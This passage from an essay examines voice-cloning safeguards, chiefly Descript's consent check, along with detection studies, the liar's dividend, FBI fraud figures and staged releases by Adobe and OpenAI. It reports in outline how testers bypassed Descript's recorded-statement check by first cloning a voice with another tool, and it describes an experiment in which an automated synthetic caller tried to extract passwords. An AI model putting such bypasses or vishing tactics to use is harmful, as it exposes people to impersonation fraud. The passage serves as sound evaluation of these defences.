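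Under the rules on Descript's help page, a customer can create a voice clone on another person's behalf by uploading that person's recorded statement. This is useful for a producer who edits a colleague's podcast. The 2019 rule that users could clone only their own voices therefore no longer applies.

Descript's ethics statement changed along with the product. Digital Trends quoted the 2019 version at the launch, and Kleene copied the same passage in *Descript Podcast Studio*. The 2019 version described a process based on "real-time verbal feedback", which ensured that people could "only create a text-to-speech model of their own voice" and gave them "sole authority" over how the voice was used. In the version online in 2026, Descript relies on "verbal consent verification", promises only that the voice's owner has authorized the model, and omits the sentence about sole authority.

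In both versions, Descript writes that people should own and control their digital voices, and advises the public to be "critical consumers of everything we see, hear, and read". Descript offers this advice alongside a consent check, whereas Lyrebird's 2017 statement offered a similar argument for public awareness instead of one. On the same page, Descript answers a question about how to detect deep fakes by saying that "it's unclear" and that the fakes may improve faster than the detectors.

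### The dead, and people who cannot speak

Customers often asked Descript to clone the voices of people who had died. The issue made the news when the makers of a documentary about the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain used a clone of his voice. In *Thoughts on cloning voices of the deceased*, Mason explained why Descript refused. He called unapproved cloning "a slippery slope" because once a company starts judging which cases are ethical, "it won't be long before anything goes". He argued that even if the Bourdain clone was acceptable, such uses did not bring enough benefit to justify making exceptions.

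A summary above Mason's post gives a different reason, which is that an estate can grant legal permission without settling whether the dead person would have wanted the clone. This is probably the better argument, because it explains why a rule should exclude the dead, at least those who left no instructions. Mason's reason explains why a company might like a simple rule, but a simple rule could also have allowed clones of people who left written permission.

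Descript's current rules also prohibit cloning the voice of anyone "unable to record the consent statement". Pat Quinn was alive, wanted the clone and could say so with his eye-tracking device, but he could not speak and so could not have recorded the statement. Lyrebird's best-known good deed would therefore not be possible under the rules of the company that absorbed it. Staff could verify consent in such cases by other means, but Descript would then be making individual judgments, which Mason wanted to avoid.

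### Outside tests

Three organisations have tested Descript's check against those of its competitors. In the most hostile test, *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to make six popular tools produce false statements in the voices of eight politicians, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron. It tried five statements for each politician, which came to 40 attempts per tool and 240 in all. It counted an attempt as a safety failure if the clip was convincing and the voice recognisable. There were 193 safety failures, about 80% of attempts.

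Descript blocked none of the researchers' 40 attempts, and 34 produced convincing clips. Its required statement prevented the researchers from using public recordings directly, but they got past it with a less restricted tool from another company. Proof News surveyed eight tools the following month and also found that Descript's check kept out clips from the internet but could be bypassed.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025) was more favourable to Descript. Its researchers chose six free or cheap products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told a US Senate subcommittee that they succeeded easily with four, which asked only for a ticked box or a similar assurance that the user had the right to clone the voice. Descript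 and Resemble AI required the user to speak a particular phrase. The researchers easily got around Resemble's check too, according to NBC Miami, which described Descript's as the only "somewhat effective safeguard" of the six.

| Product | Main safeguard | Convincing clips out of 40 (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | Easy to clone from public audio? (Consumer Reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descript | Required statement | 34 | No |
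| Resemble AI | Required phrase, recorded live | – | Yes, with a workaround |
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box; blocks some politicians | 14 | Yes |
| Speechify | Ticked box | 40 | Yes |
| PlayHT | Ticked box | 40 | Yes |
| Lovo | Ticked box | – | Yes |
| Invideo AI | Required statement | 38 | – |
| Veed | Required statement | 27 | – |

The two sets of results appear to conflict because they measure different things. Consumer Reports mainly tested what an ordinary customer could do with a clip from the internet, and Descript's check worked in that case. The Center tested what a determined group could do with several tools. ElevenLabs did best in the Center's test because it recognised the voices of American and British politicians and refused to clone them, but that safeguard doesn't protect private citizens.

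Both studies have limits. The Center's researchers knew the clips were fake when they judged them convincing. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the Consumer Reports sample was small, and that its review of company practices relied partly on the companies' own reports, with some companies not replying. Still, Descript's claim that its process *ensures* the owner's authorization is too strong. The process makes cloning without permission harder, which may be enough against casual misuse.

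Consumer Reports also found that Descript asked only for a name or email address to open an account, so a false recording would be hard to trace to its maker. Brookman recommended that companies collect credit card details, watermark the audio they generate and have users read "a unique script". Overdub's random sentences in 2019 were closer to a unique script than the fixed statement is.

### Did competitors follow?

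Descript did not answer reporters' questions about the 2024 tests, but Veed, whose tool had a similar check and weakness, did respond. Its co-founder Sabba Keynejad told Proof News that the workaround was "an unrealistic use case", because anyone who could manage it must already have cloned the voice somewhere else. That is a fair point about how much extra harm the second tool does, though an attacker might still want it for better sound or easier editing. Callum Hood, the Center's head of research, said in Michigan Public's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) that weak safeguards in some tools make all the others more vulnerable. On either view, Descript's check can protect people only as far as other companies adopt one too.

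Descript writes in its ethics statement that it hopes other companies will adopt similar safeguards, and some have. OpenAI requires a consent recording before it makes a custom voice from someone's speech. Microsoft uses a spoken statement to verify that the person consenting is the person in the training data. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a demonstration for developers, generates a new consent sentence for each speaker, much as Overdub once did, but does not yet check that the voices match, which is left to future versions.

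Some other companies have resisted such limits. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked federal and state regulators to investigate Speechify, alleging that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent impersonation scams. Two years earlier, Speechify had produced a convincing fake in all 40 of the Center's attempts. Descript has begun to offer its customers a choice of speech models from ElevenLabs. Consumer Reports had only needed to tick a box to clone a voice on ElevenLabs' $5-a-month plan.

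## Has public awareness protected people from cloned voices?

If the awareness argument is right, people should by now have learned that software can copy a voice, those who know this should be harder to fool, and their suspicion should not have reduced trust in genuine recordings too much. Researchers have tested the second prediction fairly well with voices. Most of their work on the third used video or text, so it bears on voices only indirectly.

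### Have people learned that voices can be copied?

The ideal test would be a survey that had asked people every year since 2017 whether a computer can imitate a particular person's voice. Polls about AI can easily measure general worry instead. In August 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about various consequences of AI, according to a Brennan Center essay reproduced on Longterm Wiki. But someone can worry about AI without knowing that a stranger could phone them in their daughter's voice.

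News coverage gives a rough idea of how far warnings about deepfakes have spread. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, searched five popular American news sites in March 2021 and found 11,700 articles about deepfakes. Over 60% used words such as "threat", "danger" or "warn". The comedian Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed made a fake video of Barack Obama as a public warning, and it had more than 8.4 million views.

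Many Americans had probably heard of deepfakes by 2021, but Ternovski and colleagues use the word for fake videos. A person who has learned to doubt a video of a president may never have considered that a voice on the phone could be faked too.

### Can listeners hear the difference?

Listeners now have much less to go on than the buzz and missing breaths that Timo Baumann noticed in Lyrebird's 2017 clips.

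*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested 529 people with real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. Those who heard one clip at a time identified 73% of the fakes. The fakes imitated only one speaker in each language, and the team made them with an already dated method.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial tool from ElevenLabs to clone 220 people's voices. They asked 300 listeners whether individual clips were real or AI-generated, and the listeners identified 61% of the clones. Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told this group that some voices were synthetic. When a pair combined a real voice with its clone, they said it was the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely said this about two different people who sounded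 alike, so they were not simply answering "same" every time.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less difference between cloned and real voices. They cloned 40 voices from about four minutes of audio each, then played the clones and recordings of the real speakers to 50 people. The listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human. In a second experiment, with 50 other listeners and some generic AI voices added, the figures were 70% and 72%.

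| Experiment | Listeners | Synthetic voices identified as AI | Real voices identified as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | 529 in all | 73% | 68% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | 50 | 30% | 72% |

If listeners guess at random, the two percentages add up to about 100, however often they choose "AI". The total was 141 in the first experiment and 128 in the second, but only 104 and 102 for Lavan's two groups.

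These results don't establish a clear trend, because the teams used different speakers and software. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and other noises from every clip, including the real ones, which took away one of the clues Baumann had used. Still, people in their tests could barely tell a cheap commercial clone from a real voice.

### Does knowing about clones make people harder to fool?

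All these listeners, except the group that compared speakers, knew that some of the voices were synthetic, but people answering the phone get no such warning. In the 2024 preprint of their study, Barrington and colleagues point out that people may pay less attention to a voice in real life and so be easier to fool.

Training has not helped much either. Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to half of their participants before the test, which improved accuracy by less than four percentage points. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of practice with labelled recordings. The participants did not get significantly better at telling real voices from synthetic ones, but they became more likely to label any voice as AI, perhaps because they had noticed that two thirds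 of the training recordings were synthetic. Brain recordings did show different responses to real and synthetic speech after the training, so longer practice might help more.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 listeners on the opening lines of scam calls, which is closer to the situation the founders had in mind. The listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, with "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. This suggests that they could not tell whether a voice was AI, though the team describes the result as worse than chance. The nine who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16, against 6.0 for the whole group. The sample was tiny, and the AI voices were generic, not clones of real people.

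However, a researcher who worked on a study of political deepfakes reports in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting fake video and audio of politicians. Politicians may be an easier case, since listeners often know how they speak and what they are likely to say. The same may be true of close relatives, but none of the listening experiments above used the voice of someone the participants knew well.

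People can also protect themselves by checking requests in other ways, as banks did with faxes, so perhaps hearing is the wrong thing to test. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment on this kind of caution, in which the attack was "vishing", or phishing by voice. The researchers asked 240 people to play the secretary of an invented company. An automated caller with a synthetic voice then rang them and tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number.

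The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the one before. In the first group, which only had to act professionally, 46 people gave the information away. In the fourth group, which learned that fraudsters had already attacked the company by phone and that employees were responsible for protecting its information, 20 people did. Across all four groups, 116 people kept the information safe, and 48 of them did so by putting the caller off, for example by suggesting an email or a colleague, which did not require them to recognise a synthetic voice.

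*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* probably offers the best support for the founders' claim that informed people are harder to fool. But its warnings were about phone fraud and confidential information, and none mentioned cloned voices. The participants also had nothing of their own to lose, and they heard the warning shortly before the calls. Even under these conditions, a third of the group given the strongest warning were fooled. That warning cut the attack's success rate by 57%, so an attacker could make up for it by placing about 2.3 times as many calls, which would be easy with an automated system.

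Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, because their listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. In the phone experiment, too, longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed, although this may be because people who were already suspicious asked more questions. Their advice at least partly answers Deirdre Mulligan, who asked in 2017 what an informed public could do.

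### Do people now doubt real recordings?

Ternovski and colleagues tested this in two experiments with video. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

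Among those who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the share who thought it was fake from 24% to 35%. But the warning also made people doubt the real video, and it did not help them tell the two apart. In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Those who saw the warning were again more likely to think the clip was fake.

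The warning stood directly above the video in both experiments, so it probably had a stronger effect than a news story someone read last year. But the same thing has happened outside the laboratory. Ternovski and colleagues describe a case in Pennsylvania in which police accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation.

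The closest evidence on voices comes from Lavan and colleagues, who used the same 40 human recordings in two experiments with different listeners. Listeners judged 81% of the human recordings to be human when the other voices were generic AI voices, but only 62% when the other voices were clones. People seem to trust real voices less when the fakes around them are good.

Dishonest people can exploit this doubt, as Chesney and Citron predicted when they described the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested whether American politicians gained support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. The tactic worked when people had read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen video of it.

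In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that falsely calling a recording fake can work against video as well. They showed each of 182 people in Germany, most of them students, real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored about 4.2 after the false claim and 3.0 after the apology.

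These results conflict less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues compared lying with apologising, and an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. In their video experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared lying with no response, which makes a benefit from lying harder to show. Half of their videos were also somewhat familiar to participants, who may have been less willing to disbelieve them. Still, the lie did more than avoid a confession, because the German participants who read it were more inclined to think the footage was manipulated.

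Neither team found that false claims reduced people's general trust in the media. The harm from awareness therefore seems to be doubt about particular recordings, which matters a great deal to someone who needs a court to believe a genuine one. Audio may be easier to deny than video because there is no picture to support it, but neither team tested audio alone.

### What do the fraud figures show?

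The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) compiles complaints from the public about internet crime. This edition was the first with a section on AI, which accounted for 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts losses across all complaints at $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. About 4% of reported losses therefore involved AI.

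None of these figures covers voice cloning alone. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Businesses lost more than $30 million to fraud in which criminals impersonate colleagues or suppliers, using AI-written emails and cloned voices. AARP, which represents older Americans, reports that older adults lost $352 million of the total, and mentions calls in which scammers use cloned voices to pose as relatives in distress.

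Mai and colleagues recount that in 2019 the head of a British company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier after hearing a copy of his manager's voice. The founders' comparison with Photoshop did not cover this kind of fake, an ordinary request in a familiar voice.

In the best-documented case, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in January 2024 in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call and later received a $6 million fine. A magician had made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs.

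The losses alone do not show that the awareness argument has failed. The FBI had no AI category in earlier years, so there is no trend to examine. Awareness could even raise the figure, because victims who have never heard of voice cloning will not report it. The FBI says its AI total may be too low for this sort of reason. The statistics also omit people who became suspicious and hung up.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how much people would have lost to voice-cloning fraud in 2025 if companies had kept the technology to themselves. Losses might have been lower because criminals would have had worse tools, or higher because the few with good tools would have faced an unsuspecting public. Lyrebird's own effect is even harder to isolate. Its launch was one story among thousands, and its public app copied only the user's voice, while other companies sold unrestricted cloning. For the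 same reasons, the founders could not point to any fraud that their publicity had prevented.

### What did Adobe and OpenAI achieve by holding back?

Adobe, a larger company than Lyrebird, showed its VoCo prototype in 2016 but never released it. This did not keep the technology off the market for long. The following year, Lyrebird announced a system that needed a twentieth as much audio, and by 2019 Descript was offering selected customers much the same kind of voice editing. Adobe prevented its own product from being used for fraud, but criminals soon had other options. Adobe's demonstration also informed the public to some extent, which Lyrebird's founders wanted to do by releasing their technology.

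OpenAI released its voice technology in stages. It used its Voice Engine in ChatGPT in September 2023 and offered developers six preset voices that November, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. Professional actors had recorded a 15-second sample for each. In March 2024 the company previewed custom voices but limited them to a small group of customers. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's next generation of audio models also launched with only preset voices. Salama (2025) announced wider access that December in *Updates for developers building with voice*, but only for "eligible customers", who must go through OpenAI's sales staff.

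The fake Biden call came two months before OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, so withholding the tool could not have prevented it. Withholding it also did not stop the Center for Countering Digital Hate from producing convincing fakes with other companies' tools that spring. Barrington and colleagues similarly say that if some companies don't use watermarks, scammers will move to those companies.

This supports de Brébisson's claim that someone else would have built the technology. But OpenAI's restrictions probably prevented some misuse of its own system, especially by people who would not have looked for another tool, and OpenAI could still sell custom voices to businesses.
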